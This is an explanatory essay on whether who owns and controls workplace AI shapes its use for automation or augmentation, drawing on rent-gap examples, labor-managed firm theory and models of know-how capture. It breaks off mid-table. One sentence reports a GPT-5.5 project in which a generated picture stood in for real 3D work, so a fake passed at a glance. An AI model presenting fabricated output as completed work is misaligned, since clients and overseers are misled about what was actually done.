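# Does who owns and controls AI tools shape whether they augment or replace workers?

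## Ownership, control, augmentation and replacement

Technology companies build most of the artificial intelligence (AI) that people encounter at work. Employers decide whether to buy it, and employees then work with it, work under it or lose tasks to it. People have long disputed whether machines turn out differently when workers make those choices. For AI, the question is whether it would help people more at their jobs and replace them less if workers owned the systems, could veto them, or licensed out the know-how that the systems learn from. The answer depends on what "own" and "help" mean, and each word can mean several things.

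### Income rights and control rights

The owner of a tool usually holds two rights, though different people can hold them. An income right is a claim on the money the tool earns, and a control right is the power to decide whether, how and for what people use it.

Owning a taxi, sharing in its income and controlling its use can be separated. If an investor buys the car and leases it to a driver for a fixed weekly fee, the driver chooses the hours and streets and keeps any fares above the fee. The driver has most of the control, and the two split the income. If a taxi company instead owns the car, pays the driver 40 percent of the fares and has a dispatcher assign every trip, the driver still shares the income but has almost no control. A driver who owns the car outright but takes every trip from an app, at the app's price, also has little say over how the car earns money.

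Ownership and control can also be separate within firms. An employee who owns shares in the company receives part of the profit from a new system but usually has no say in whether the company installs it. A union that can block the system does have a say, though it may never receive any of the profit.

### What there is to own

Unlike a taxi, which is one object, workplace AI has at least four parts, and different parties can hold each of them. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, the economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) use the example of Electrician's Assistant, a tool at the electrical services company Schneider Electric. A technician sends in pictures of a faulty machine. A large language model, the kind of AI that reads and writes text, matches them against a database of past faults, and the tool suggests repair steps.

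The underlying model is a very large set of numbers fixed by training. Its developer usually keeps it and sells access. For example, the AI company Anthropic charges $8 for every million tokens (fragments of words) that a customer sends to its strongest generally available model and $40 for every million that the model returns, according to the product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic also keeps a good deal of control after the sale. It reroutes many queries about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models, and by default it requires customers to accept 30 days of data retention. By contrast, anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the developer then has no practical way to ration its use.

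Work data, the records of how people do their jobs, can also be owned. In Schneider's case, these are mostly experienced electricians' write-ups of faults. Employers tend to hold such records, and Acemoglu and colleagues observe that firms increasingly train AI on their own employees' expert performance, while intellectual property law offers little protection. Freelancers can be better placed, because some are free to sell copies of past work. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished projects from freelancers to test AI on them, and paid an average of $41 each. The projects in their final collection had cost an average of $633 when the professionals first did them. The record of a job can therefore be sold separately from the job itself, in this case at a low price.

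The application, or agent, is the software that sets up a model for a particular job. It includes instructions, screens, a connection to the firm's files and, for an agent, the ability to carry out a series of actions by itself. Schneider developed its own, while other organizations use contractors. Accenture Federal Services, for example, worked with the US patent office to develop a search tool for the office's examiners. Employers, their suppliers and gig work platforms hold most of these applications and agents.

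The last step is the decision to deploy, which belongs to the employer almost everywhere. Acemoglu and colleagues write that workers as a group currently have no meaningful voice in it. Their comparison of two tools suggests how much this decision matters. Empowerment Companion is an AI assistant for cleaners, developed by a start-up and a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities. It explains tasks, shows how to remove a grease stain and checks the finished work by camera. Amazon uses the other tool, the Amazon Flex app, to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. The economists guess that the two differ little as technology. They attribute the difference to intention, since Empowerment Companion aims to support the worker's autonomy, while Flex apparently aims at central monitoring and control. They also admit that they cannot tell whether employers will one day find it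 more profitable to use Empowerment Companion like Flex, which an employer with the control right would be free to do.

### Five kinds of technology

Automation means a machine or program takes over a task that a worker used to do. Augmentation means a tool makes a worker more capable at a task they still do. New tasks are tasks that did not exist before a technology and that require human skill.

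Acemoglu and colleagues use finer categories because they want to know what happens to the market value of expertise. They argue that expertise commands a high wage when an economically valuable activity requires it and few people have it, and their five categories follow from this. For example, school crossing guards and air traffic controllers both keep traffic from colliding, but crossing guards typically earn around $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. This is mainly because almost any able-bodied adult can learn the first job in a few days, while the second takes years to learn. In the table, labor's share is the part of income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital.

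| Category | Example | Value of expertise | Labor's share | Good for workers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | Electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster electric stripper | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Automating | Robot that installs cable | Down | Down | No |
| Expertise-leveling | Fingertip blood-oxygen meter | Up for newcomers, perhaps down for incumbents | Up or down | Ambiguous |
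| New task-creating | Ethernet, fiber optics, lighting that senses occupants | Up | Up | Yes |

All five raise output per hour, but a better cable stripper gets only an "ambiguous" because the price of the work may fall. Suppose the new stripper lets an electrician install 50% more cable in an hour, and competition then halves the price per meter installed. An hour's work now brings in 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times what it did before. If the price fell by less than a third, the electrician would earn more per hour. The tool itself doesn't determine how far the price falls.

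Automation harms workers in two ways. It reduces demand for people to do the task, and it makes scarce know-how cheap, which hurts most when the task was the expert part of the job. Screenwriters welcomed word processors because they took over some of the labor but not the storytelling. AI that writes scripts automates the storytelling itself. Still, the economists do not consider automation bad in itself, since it lowers prices and can raise the wages of those who stay employed.

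Expertise-leveling tools let people with less training do work that only specialists could do before. A medical technician can put an oxygen meter on a patient's finger to get a reading that once required a blood draw, a laboratory analysis and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. The technician gains, but the specialists gain only if they can move on to harder work. Ride-hailing apps did something similar to taxi driving by making knowledge of the streets unnecessary. American taxi drivers and chauffeurs earned 67 percent of the average income in 2000 and 55 percent in 2018. The apps probably explain much of that fall, though the figures compare two different populations of drivers, and many of the 2018 drivers would never have driven a taxi under the old rules.

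Technology that creates new tasks avoids these problems, which is why Acemoglu and colleagues call only this kind "unambiguously pro-worker". Fiber optics, for example, gave electricians new work that required new knowledge, and it made no existing specialist redundant. The effect has been large over time. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940.

"Unambiguously" is still a strong word, and the paper gives reasons to soften it. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, most of them in warehouses and delivery. The work was arguably new, but the skills were abundant and the pay was low, so the economists consider it closer to more work than to new work. New tasks also don't necessarily go to the people who lost old ones. After 1980, automation hit factory and clerical jobs hardest, while much of the new work appeared in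 professional and managerial occupations that often require far more schooling. The economist Joshua Gans, like the three economists, wants technology to make incomes more equal, but he says he still does not know what pro-worker AI is after reading the paper that sets out to define it.

### One job, three tools

The paper's thought experiment about aircraft mechanics shows how the categories are useful and where Gans has a point. The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. Mechanics must pass federal exams to be certified, and those without certification work under supervision. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics.

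The Aviation Maintenance Automator is a hard hat fitted with cameras, microphones and heat sensors that gives the wearer step-by-step instructions. The wearer needs only basic training with tools and a willingness to follow directions, and the device's makers hope eventually to replace the wearer with a robot. Even if airlines hired more mechanics, their pay would fall because the job would no longer require scarce skills.

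The AMT Assistant (AMT is short for the mechanic's job title) is designed for trained mechanics. The mechanic uploads test data, photographs and notes, and the tool recommends further tests and procedures. It also completes the regulatory paperwork and offers simulated faults for practice. Mechanics can use it to take on rare problems they couldn't handle before. It also lets novices do work that previously only veterans could do, so it is partly expertise-leveling, and some veterans might reasonably dislike it.

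AMT Liftoff retrains aircraft mechanics to service spacecraft, first in a virtual hangar and then with live support on the job. Almost no one already works in spacecraft maintenance, so the retrained mechanics have few existing workers to undercut. The economists call the tool unequivocally pro-worker but concede that it may be a rare case.

Even the Automator would benefit some workers. It would probably make the trade easier to enter for people who now earn less elsewhere, and pilots and cabin crew would spend less time grounded. Whether a tool is good for workers therefore depends on which workers are counted, which the definition doesn't specify.

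The three tools could plausibly all use the same model and much the same maintenance records. They differ in the application and in what the buyer wants it for. An airline has obvious reasons to buy the Automator or the Assistant. It has much less reason to pay for Liftoff, which prepares its mechanics to leave, so the natural customer for Liftoff is a spaceflight company or the mechanics themselves.

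### Who gains, what is automated, what is invented

A change in ownership can alter who receives the gains from AI, which tasks it automates, or which tools people invent. One of these can change without the others. If the airline's mechanics own a fifth of its shares, they collect part of the savings from the Automator, but the airline may still use it in the hangar exactly as before. A veto would let them keep the Automator out, but it wouldn't create an Assistant. Someone will build one only if they expect enough customers to cover the cost. A finding that employee-owned firms pay better is evidence about who receives the gains, not about what those firms automate or what their suppliers develop.

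Employers who control AI tools can still build ones that help workers. In 2024 developers at a Chinese gig platform noticed that couriers with hearing impairments were losing out because the job required phone calls to customers. They added a chatbot to the delivery app that converts speech to text and text to speech. The gap in customer reviews closed, and these couriers, who tended to have more experience, went on to outperform their hearing colleagues. This did not require giving the couriers a share of the platform or a vote. Acemoglu and colleagues believe the market supplies too few such tools, partly because automation can let firms keep money that would otherwise go to wages. But they also say that no authoritative estimates exist and that their evidence on where AI effort goes is anecdotal.

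### How much paid work AI can do

Until recently AI agents could complete very little paid work from start to finish. The Remote Labor Index tests them on 240 freelance projects, including architectural plans, animations and data analysis, which took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The score is the share of projects on which a majority finds the AI's work at least as good and fit for a reasonable client to accept. In October 2025 the best agent that Mazeika and colleagues tested scored 2.5 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by July 2026, helped by better software around the model, including a second agent that criticizes drafts. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that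 Claude Fable 5.2, a model on general sale, scored 41.3 percent, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The index omits much of what jobs involve, such as dealing with clients, working in a team and doing anything physical. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that AI could automate all projects as self-contained as those in the index without automating whole professions. Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, has since tested six models on its own staff's work, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard it sets for employees. Cost is the main obstacle to automating physical work. Robots can perform three-quarters of physical job tasks in the US, largely in limited settings, but they can compete with human wages on 0.3 percent of job tasks, according to Anthropic's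 *What work can robots do?* (2026).

The rise in the index weakens one argument for augmentation. Acemoglu and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI would more often be useful as a collaborator than as a replacement, because only a replacement has to be nearly flawless. Scores were then in the low single digits. At 41 percent, the argument still applies in a narrower form, because more than half the projects fail and somebody has to identify which ones. Software is poorly suited to that task. When the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, it passed 17.9 percent of the projects by an earlier model, GPT-5.5, while human evaluators passed 6.3 percent. In one failed project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, and detecting the fake required opening the 3D file and inspecting the geometry. An employer that hands whole projects to AI still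 needs a person who knows how to check the work this way.

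## Why ownership might or might not affect the choice of machine

In the simplest economic model, an airline and a group of mechanics running their own hangar would buy the same machines. The economist Paul Samuelson wrote in 1957 that in a competitive economy it doesn't matter whether capital hires labor or labor hires capital. Anyone who thinks ownership affects the choice of machine has to identify which of his assumptions fails.

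### When ownership is irrelevant

The assumptions are demanding. The economist Gregory Dow (2025) sets them out in *The labor-managed firm, Herbert Gintis, and me*. Everything anyone cares about must have its own price, including each quality level of the same good. Buyers and sellers must know the quality of what they trade, and none of them can influence a price. Courts must enforce every contract at no cost, and one person's production or consumption must not directly affect anyone else.

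Skillman and Dow (2005) explain in *Collective Choice and Control Rights in Firms* that, under these conditions, people can decide how to earn money separately from how to spend it. All the owners, whether investors or workers, then want the firm to have the highest possible market value. A mechanic who owns part of the hangar and dislikes a new machine does best to let the firm install it, take a share of the gain and find an equally good job elsewhere. The economist Axel Leijonhufvud pointed out that this leaves standard production theory unable to explain why investors hire workers in most manufacturing firms, rather than the reverse.

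The weak point in this argument is the assumption that a worker who loses a job can find an equally good one. That is true in a perfect labor market, where another employer will pay the same for the same skill, but many real workers would have to take a large pay cut.

### The gap between 60 and 80

Suppose a task brings in 100. The worker who does it earns 80 and could earn 60 elsewhere. The 60 is the worker's outside option, and the 20 the worker earns above that is a rent.

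An outside owner automates if the machine costs less than the worker's wage of 80. A worker who owns the business automates only if the machine costs less than the 60 they could earn at another job. Doing the task themselves brings in 100, while handing it to the machine and working elsewhere brings in 100 minus the machine's cost, plus 60.

| Cost of machine | Outside owner | Incomes of owner and worker | Worker-owner | Worker-owner's income |
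|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Keeps the worker | 20 and 80 | Keeps the task | 100 |
| 70 | Automates | 30 and 60 | Keeps the task | 100 |
| 50 | Automates | 50 and 60 | Automates | 110 |
| 10 | Automates | 90 and 60 | Automates | 150 |

Ownership changes the choice of machine only when automating costs between 60 and 80. At a cost of 70, an outside owner gains 10 by automating and the worker loses 20, so their combined income falls. Below 60, either an outside owner or a worker who owned the machine would automate, and ownership affects only who keeps the gain.

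Giving the worker shares has a different effect from giving the worker a veto. If the worker holds some shares but the outside owner still decides, the threshold stays at 80. If the worker has a veto and no shares, the worker would block even the machine that costs 10, because the worker loses 20 whatever the machine costs. The owner could offer compensation, but automating saves the owner 80 minus the cost of the machine, which covers a payment of 20 only if the machine costs less than 60. A veto combined with bargaining therefore leads to the same machines as worker ownership, although the outside owner may keep much of the gain.

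Bargaining could also close the gap without a veto. If the machine costs 70, the worker could offer to do the task for 65, and both sides would be better off than with the machine. The example therefore holds only if something keeps pay from falling. An employer may pay above the market rate so that workers fear losing their jobs and work harder, in which case paying 65 would get worse work. National union contracts, licensing rules and norms can also keep pay up. If workers and firms can bargain over both pay and employment without friction, ownership again does not affect the choice of machine.

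### What happens as AI gets cheaper

When the machine's price is falling, worker ownership delays automation of the task but does not prevent it. The price takes about two years and nine months to cross the gap from 80 to 60 if it falls by 10 percent a year, and five months if it halves every year. Over a longer period, the effect on income matters more. As the last column of the table shows, a worker-owner earns 150 when the machine costs 10, while an employee who lost the task still earns 60.

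However, the outside option might fall from 60 to 30 if AI also takes over the jobs that the worker could have moved to. With the wage fixed at 80 by contract, the gap would then run from 30 to 80, and even a price that halves every year would take 17 months to cross it. If the wage also fell and stayed a third above the outside option, the gap would run only from 30 to 40, and the delay would again be five months. Ownership therefore affects the timing most where AI weakens the wider job market but doesn't lower a protected group's pay.

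### Do firms automate well-paid tasks first?

The example is a simplified version of a model by Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*. Each group of workers has a base wage, and some tasks pay a markup on it. Firms automate a task inefficiently when the machine's cost falls between two amounts (for a worker who produces one unit):

base wage × markup on this task > cost of machine > base wage × average markup

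The 80 and 60 in the example come from multiplying a base wage of 50 by the task's markup of 1.6 and by the average markup of 1.2, respectively.

The model predicts that firms will aim automation at tasks with high rents. If two tasks need the same skill, but one pays 80 and the other 60, and a machine can do either for 70, the firm automates only the one that pays 80. Acemoglu and Restrepo prove the general result for when new machines are equally suited to high-rent and low-rent tasks.

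They then looked for the pattern in the United States between 1980 and 2016. They divided workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and immigrant status, and estimated the share of each group's tasks that automation had displaced. If machines remove the jobs with high rents, wages should fall most for the better-paid members of an exposed group, since the worst-paid had no rent to lose. Wages roughly followed this pattern. For every additional 10 percentage points of displaced tasks, they fell by about 16 percent in the lower part of a group and by 25 to 30 percent between its 70th and 90th percentiles. At the very top, wages fell about as little as at the bottom, which fits the model if machines could not do some of the best-paid work.

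High pay can also compensate for danger or discomfort. If the extra 20 in the example only makes up for a hazardous job, the worker loses nothing by leaving, and a worker-owner would also automate at any cost below 80. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a 1977 survey of working conditions to remove this part of pay, which lowered their estimate of the average rent in automated jobs, relative to the group's other jobs, from 37 to 28 percent. Their overall figure is about 35 percent, close to the one-third premium in the example.

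Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation's cost savings raised productivity by 3 percent over the whole period, and that the loss of high-rent jobs offset 60 to 90 percent of this gain. They set the average cost saving at 30 percent. If the wage is 80, the machine would cost between 55 and 60, and a 35 percent rent puts the worker's outside option at 59. A worker-owner would therefore have been nearly indifferent to the average machine, and would presumably have accepted some machines and refused others rather than rejecting most of them.

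The data also cannot establish that firms chose these tasks because of the rents. Robots may simply have been good at welding and painting, which happened to pay well. The study infers automation from changes in whole industries and doesn't compare worker-owned firms with investor-owned ones. It makes a gap as large as the one between 60 and 80 plausible, but it doesn't show that a different owner would have chosen differently.

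### Tools that employers do not buy

Acemoglu and colleagues extend this reasoning from machines that replace workers to tools that make workers more capable. Their example is a firm with a very profitable product that depends on its employees' specialized knowledge. Those employees can command rents, so managers have a reason to prefer technology that makes them easier to replace over tools that make them more essential. Where managers and unions are in conflict, managers may also want automation to strengthen their bargaining position.

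Suppose the worker in the example could use an AI assistant that costs 5 and raises the value of the task from 100 to 115. If the wage stays at 80, the outside owner makes 30 with the assistant and 35 with a machine that does the original task for 65, so the owner buys the machine. A worker-owner would earn 110 with the assistant and 95 with the machine, so they would choose the assistant. If the assistant also raised the employee's wage, the outside owner would have even less reason to buy it.

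One objection is that firms would buy such tools if they were profitable. Acemoglu and colleagues raise this objection themselves and partly accept it, since the tools may not work well enough yet or other uses of AI may be more profitable. In the example, an assistant that raised the value of the task to 125 would earn the outside owner 40 and beat the machine. But the objection does not cover an assistant that raises the value to 115, because the machine is then more profitable for the owner but produces less total income. The economists offer only anecdotal evidence of how common such cases are.

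Software can also reduce rents without taking over the worker's task. An employer that pays well partly to motivate people has less reason to do so once it can enforce compliance with cameras and activity logs. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a call center company in Colombia whose system monitors employees at home, records them as idle when they stop typing and sends managers screenshots of them eating at their desks. A worker-owner has no rent to take back from themselves, although members of a larger worker-owned firm might still want to monitor one another.

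AI developers have their own reasons for what they build, and changing who owns the customer's firm would do less to address them. Leading AI companies already know how to make and sell automation software, and start-ups build on their platforms or hope to be bought by them. Many researchers regard artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that exceed all human capabilities, as the field's highest goal. A developer who expects it within a few years has little reason to spend those years on an assistant for electricians. The US tax code also taxes hiring people much more heavily than investing in algorithms. A cooperative would buy from the same developers under the same tax code. Its members might also dislike tools that require them to learn new skills, which Acemoglu and colleagues list among the reasons firms hold back from adopting such tools.

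Acemoglu and colleagues expect the market to correct some of this if worker-friendly tools prove profitable. Workers with money to spend could speed that up by buying such tools. One small cooperative is unlikely to cover the development cost, so workers would probably need to control purchasing across many workplaces before they could affect what gets invented.

### The theory of worker-run firms

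The worker-owner in the example works alone, but when several workers own a firm, they have to decide whose task the machine will do. Economists call a firm labor-managed if its workers hold ultimate control, even if they elect managers and take orders from them.

Benjamin Ward proposed an early model of the worker-managed firm in 1958. Members receive no wages and divide whatever remains after other costs, an arrangement that *Dividends, Labor Remuneration, and Worker Shares in Worker Cooperatives* (2024) explores as a practical design. Economists who built on the model assumed that such a firm would maximize income per member. This goal can lead it to automate when an outside owner would not. For example, ten members might each bring in 100, and a machine might replace one of them for 70. If the other nine can expel the tenth without compensation, they share 930 and receive about 103 each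 instead of 100. They would benefit from any machine that cost less than 100, whereas an outside owner paying wages of 80 would benefit only if it cost less than 80.

Dow argues that these models gave labor-managed firms unnecessary flaws by leaving out a market for memberships. If the tenth member owns a place in the firm, the others must buy it back. The place is worth 40 to its holder, the difference between 100 inside the firm and 60 outside. A machine at 70 plus a payment of 40 costs more than the 100 it brings in, so the nine keep their colleague, and the threshold returns to 60. The rules for expelling and compensating members therefore matter as much as worker ownership itself. Dow (2018), in *The Theory of the Labor-Managed Firm*, also concludes that much of the theoretical work from the 1960s to the 1980s did not hold up well against empirical evidence.

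With perfect markets and tradable memberships, worker-run and investor-run firms behave identically, as in Samuelson's remark. Dow found that they can also behave identically at the opposite extreme, where courts enforce nothing and people keep their promises on pay and effort only because the others might quit if they didn't. He concludes that the two kinds of firm can differ only if markets are imperfect and there is some asymmetry between capital and labor. In *The Labor-Managed Firm*, he bases that asymmetry on the fact that people can transfer capital to someone else but not their skills and time.

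One consequence is that workers find it hard to raise money. In an interview published by Simon Fraser University (2018), Dow explains that outside investors without control may fear that a labor-managed firm will pay high wages and then declare bankruptcy. Employees of an investor-owned firm may fear that it will pay high dividends and then go bankrupt owing them wages, but in industries that need a lot of capital, attracting capital is usually the harder problem. Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, whose work Dow reviews, add that workers rarely have enough wealth to buy the equipment or to offer as collateral, and that they dislike investing their savings in the firm that already provides their income. They expect worker-run firms to pay more for capital but to need less monitoring, since members gain directly from their own effort and can see what their colleagues do.

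Slow automation in a cooperative is hard to interpret because it may reflect higher borrowing costs rather than a preference for human work. If borrowing adds 20 percent to what the cooperative pays for equipment, a machine that costs an investor-owned firm 55 costs the cooperative 66. The members will reject it at that price, even though they would have bought it at 55. They may reject an AI assistant for the same reason.

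### Voting on technology

Members also disagree, and a majority can choose a technology that lowers the firm's total income. *Institutional Inertia* (Valderrama, 2009) illustrates this with 15 explorers who choose between two islands. On the gold island, eight can work and each produces 10, for a total of 80. On the diamond island, only seven can work, but each produces 12, for a total of 84. Productive explorers could earn 7 without the expedition's equipment, and the others could earn nothing.

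If the explorers own the equipment, they vote first on which island to choose and later on how to divide the output. On the diamond island, the eight who cannot work would have a majority and would take everything above 7 from the seven who can. On the gold island, the productive explorers are the majority and keep their 10. So the eight who can mine gold vote for gold, and the group gives up 4. They cannot avoid this loss by bargaining, because nobody can commit to a future division and each explorer's abilities are private until they land.

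A king who owned the equipment would choose diamonds, because he would pay productive workers only their outside option of 7 and keep 35, compared with 24 on the gold island. Diamonds are also the efficient choice in this case. But if each gold miner produced 11, the king would still choose diamonds even though gold would be worth 88 in total, because his own take from gold would be only 32. Valderrama proves that, under the model's assumptions, cooperatives lean more than outside owners toward technologies that make many people moderately productive rather than a few very productive.

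Applied to AI, this suggests that a cooperative would favor an expertise-leveling tool, which helps most members a little, over one that multiplies the output of a few experts. The model doesn't imply less automation, though, because a majority could still automate the minority's work.

The explorers might also refuse to sell to the king when his choice of machine is better. If he offered them his entire gain of 35, each explorer would receive 2.33 from the sale and at most 7 for working, for a total of at most 9.33. The eight gold miners each get 10 now, and they have the votes to block the sale.

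### How technology can select its owner

The explorers' ownership affects which island they choose, and that choice gives the majority a reason to keep the ownership. Ugo Pagano and Robert Rowthorn developed a broader theory of this kind in *Ownership, technology and institutional stability* (1994), and Pagano returned to it in *Technical assets and property rights* (2013). They reject the assumption that ownership and technology have no effect on each other.

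Technology can affect who owns a firm. Some resources are hard to monitor or are worth much more in one firm than anywhere else, such as a machinist's knowledge of one factory's equipment or a custom-built production line. If the people who supply these resources don't own the firm, it must bear the cost of supervising them or protecting them against unfair treatment. Making them owners saves that cost, so ownership tends to go to them.

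Ownership can also influence the choice of technology. Workers who control a firm can safely learn skills that are useful only there, because no outside owner can dismiss them afterward. Investors who control a firm can safely buy specialized equipment, but they have reason to prefer jobs in which workers are easy to supervise and replace. Each group of owners therefore builds up the resources that make its own ownership efficient.

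This can produce more than one stable outcome, as in this example with invented numbers. Each entry is the firm's income after finance and supervision costs.

| | Technology built around workers' know-how | Technology built around specialized machines |
|---|---|---|
| Workers own the firm | 110 | 90 |
| Investors own the firm | 95 | 105 |

Investors who own the firm choose the machines, because income is then 105 rather than 95. Transferring ownership to the workers while keeping the machines would reduce income to 90. Workers who own the firm choose the know-how, and selling the firm to investors would then reduce income from 110 to 95. Both combinations can last, even though the one with investors and machines is worth only 105. Moving from one to the other requires changing ownership and technology together.

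Bowles and Gintis reach a similar result by looking at workers' wealth. Worker-run firms are easier to form when workers have savings, and Bowles and Gintis argue that more such firms would leave workers with more savings. An economy could therefore stay with few worker-run firms or with many.

If this theory is right, comparing worker-owned and investor-owned firms cannot by itself show that the two kinds of owner choose different machines, because the cooperatives may have formed where the technology already depended on skilled people. A worker buyout could also have disappointing results for years if the workers inherit equipment and software designed for closely supervised, replaceable staff and must buy new tools before they can work differently.

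## Economic models of worker ownership of AI

AI weakens Dow's assumption that people cannot transfer their skills to someone else, because a company can record skilled workers and train a system to reproduce part of what they do. In one rollout, more than 5,000 customer support workers received an AI assistant trained on the conversations of successful colleagues. Productivity rose by 15 percent on average, and novices and less skilled workers gained the most, according to *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026). Companies may also capture physical skills this way. *Robotics Is Coming for Workers’ Data. It’s Time for a National Response* (McCullough, Newman and Nguyen, 2026) describes robotics companies turning to workplaces for training data, and a photograph from May 2026 shows factory workers in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu wearing head cameras that record their movements.

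Economists have recently published four models that bear on who should own AI, the data behind it or the firms that use it. They rely on algebra and illustrative numbers, and none uses data from firms whose workers own their AI.

### When headquarters can copy what a manager knows

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument against central planning. Hayek argued that much useful knowledge is local or hard to put into words, so no central office can gather it, and the person on the spot should decide. The paper's model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain.

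No contract can oblige a café manager to learn a neighborhood's tastes, so managers learn only as much as they expect to be paid for. They bargain over their pay, and the result depends on what they could earn without a deal. If bargaining fails, a manager who owns the café and its ovens can run it alone, an option that a manager who owns nothing doesn't have.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig calculate each manager's pay by averaging what the manager adds over every order in which the three parties could join the deal. The manager's value alone then has a weight of one half, the value of the manager and headquarters together has a weight of one sixth, and the value of all three together has a weight of one third. The value of all three together is the same whoever owns the cafés, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

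Suppose some extra learning would add 60 to what the manager and headquarters can earn together from one café. If headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them, which multiplies the 60 by a factor λ. The manager's reward is a sixth of that, or 10λ. If the manager owns the café, there is no such multiplier, but the manager could also earn a fraction α of the 60 alone. The reward is then 10 + 30α. Central ownership gives the manager the stronger incentive if 10λ > 10 + 30α, which simplifies to the condition in the paper's first proposition:

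λ > 1 + 3α

If a manager could realize half the value alone, coordination would have to multiply it by more than 2.5. If the manager could realize only a tenth, a factor of 1.3 would be enough. Central ownership always gives headquarters more reason to invest, so it can be better overall even when the condition fails.

The second proposition adds local knowledge that only a café's manager can hold and without which the café is worthless. Headquarters no longer gains from owning the second café while it bargains with the first manager, because it can't run the second café without that café's manager. The multiplier disappears, and the comparison is between 10 and 10 + 30α. Headquarters' incentives are the same in both cases. The managers should therefore own the cafés, however valuable coordination would otherwise be.

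If AI turns the manager's knowledge into something that headquarters can store and copy, the multiplier applies again, and the outcome again depends on the first condition. AI also helps headquarters process more information at once. In a version of the model with ten managers who could each realize half the value alone, λ must exceed about 3.2 if headquarters can coordinate only five cafés, but only 1.6 if it can coordinate all ten.

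Something similar happened in the 1980s with much simpler software. The Mrs. Fields cookie chain used a central system to tell its stores when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Store managers then followed this plan instead of making their own.

AI can also move knowledge from headquarters to local owners. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that a franchise's headquarters often has the tacit knowledge, in marketing and supply chains for example, while a manual already spells out many local decisions. An independent restaurant owner with good AI could forecast demand and manage stock in ways that once required a large company. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI could spread knowledge this way, but they expect central ownership to prevail wherever the gains from coordination are large. Goldfarb's argument depends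 on many people having access to strong AI, which he thinks open models and competition between developers would encourage.

The model supports a narrower claim about workers than it might seem to, because it includes local managers but not the people who serve the coffee. They would still be employees if the manager owned the café. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's other example, field technicians and a dispatcher, is closer to workers owning their tools, but each technician works alone and never has to agree with colleagues on how to use the tools. "Efficient" also refers to total income, so a manager whose knowledge has moved to headquarters may well earn less even if the chain as a whole earns more.

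### Why workers might hide what they know

In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, AI makes local knowledge transferable without anyone deciding to reveal it. In *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025), workers decide whether to reveal it.

The model has one firm, several workers and two periods. In the first period, workers do their jobs and choose how much know-how to reveal in the records the firm keeps. In the second, the firm can use AI trained on those records. If a worker and the firm fail to agree on pay, the AI can still produce some of the job's output, either by itself or by guiding an unskilled replacement.

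Suppose a worker produces 10 and splits it equally with the firm, so the worker earns 5. If the firm could use an AI to produce 6 in the worker's place, the two sides have only the remaining 4 to split, and the worker's pay falls to 2. Pay falls even if the AI never replaces anyone, as long as the threat of replacement is credible.

Workers who expect this have a reason to hide some of their know-how in the first period, even though hiding it takes effort and lowers output. If workers lose nothing by hiding know-how and all the know-how they reveal would improve the AI, they reveal none. The firm then gets no output in the first period and no useful AI in the second, so it would have been better off promising never to train on the records. This case is extreme because most people can't do their jobs without showing how they do them. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* adds that where an AI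 assistant organizes the work, hiding know-how may mean giving up the assistant. If workers would lose that much by hiding what they know, the model implies that they reveal it and accept lower pay later.

Cullen and colleagues also tested whether people hold back when they know their work can be used to train AI. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary, *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, the March 2026 version of their paper reports an experiment with 971 people on Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Half watched a video explaining that companies can train AI on records of people's work, including their survey answers. The rest watched a similar video that did not mention this training. The researchers then offered participants a $10 bonus for permission to use the survey data they had already provided. Among people who had seen the explanation,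 41 percent refused, compared with 25 percent of the others. Those who had seen the explanation were also less willing to take future surveys at their existing pay.

The refusals cost people money, which makes them better evidence than stated opinions. They are weaker evidence that people were protecting their future pay, as the model assumes. One person's answers make little difference to an AI trained on hundreds of people's, so a survey taker who cared only about future pay would probably have taken the $10. Some may have overestimated how much their data mattered, and others may have objected on principle or worried about privacy. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (2026) also raises the possibility that even people who want to improve AI doubt it will apply their knowledge with enough sensitivity to context. The experiment also concerned survey work, so it doesn't show how much know-how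 people hide from their main employers.

### Selling work data alone or together

Participants favored an individual right to sell their work data. Cullen and colleagues show that this right can leave workers worse off than if the AI did not exist.

Suppose two workers each produce 10 and, without AI, earn 5. An AI trained on either worker's data can produce 6 in a vacant job, and adding the other's data doesn't improve it. Each worker owns their data and can withdraw it if pay talks fail. But if one worker leaves, the firm still has the other's data, so the AI can still produce 6 in the vacant job. Keeping the worker therefore adds only 4, which the worker and the firm split equally. Each worker earns 2, the same as if the firm owned all the data.

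If the two workers bargain together and talks fail, the firm has no workers and no data, so it produces nothing. The whole 20 is therefore up for negotiation, and each worker earns 5.

| AI's output in an empty post | Each worker's pay, bargaining singly | Each worker's pay, bargaining together |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 12 | 0 | 6 |

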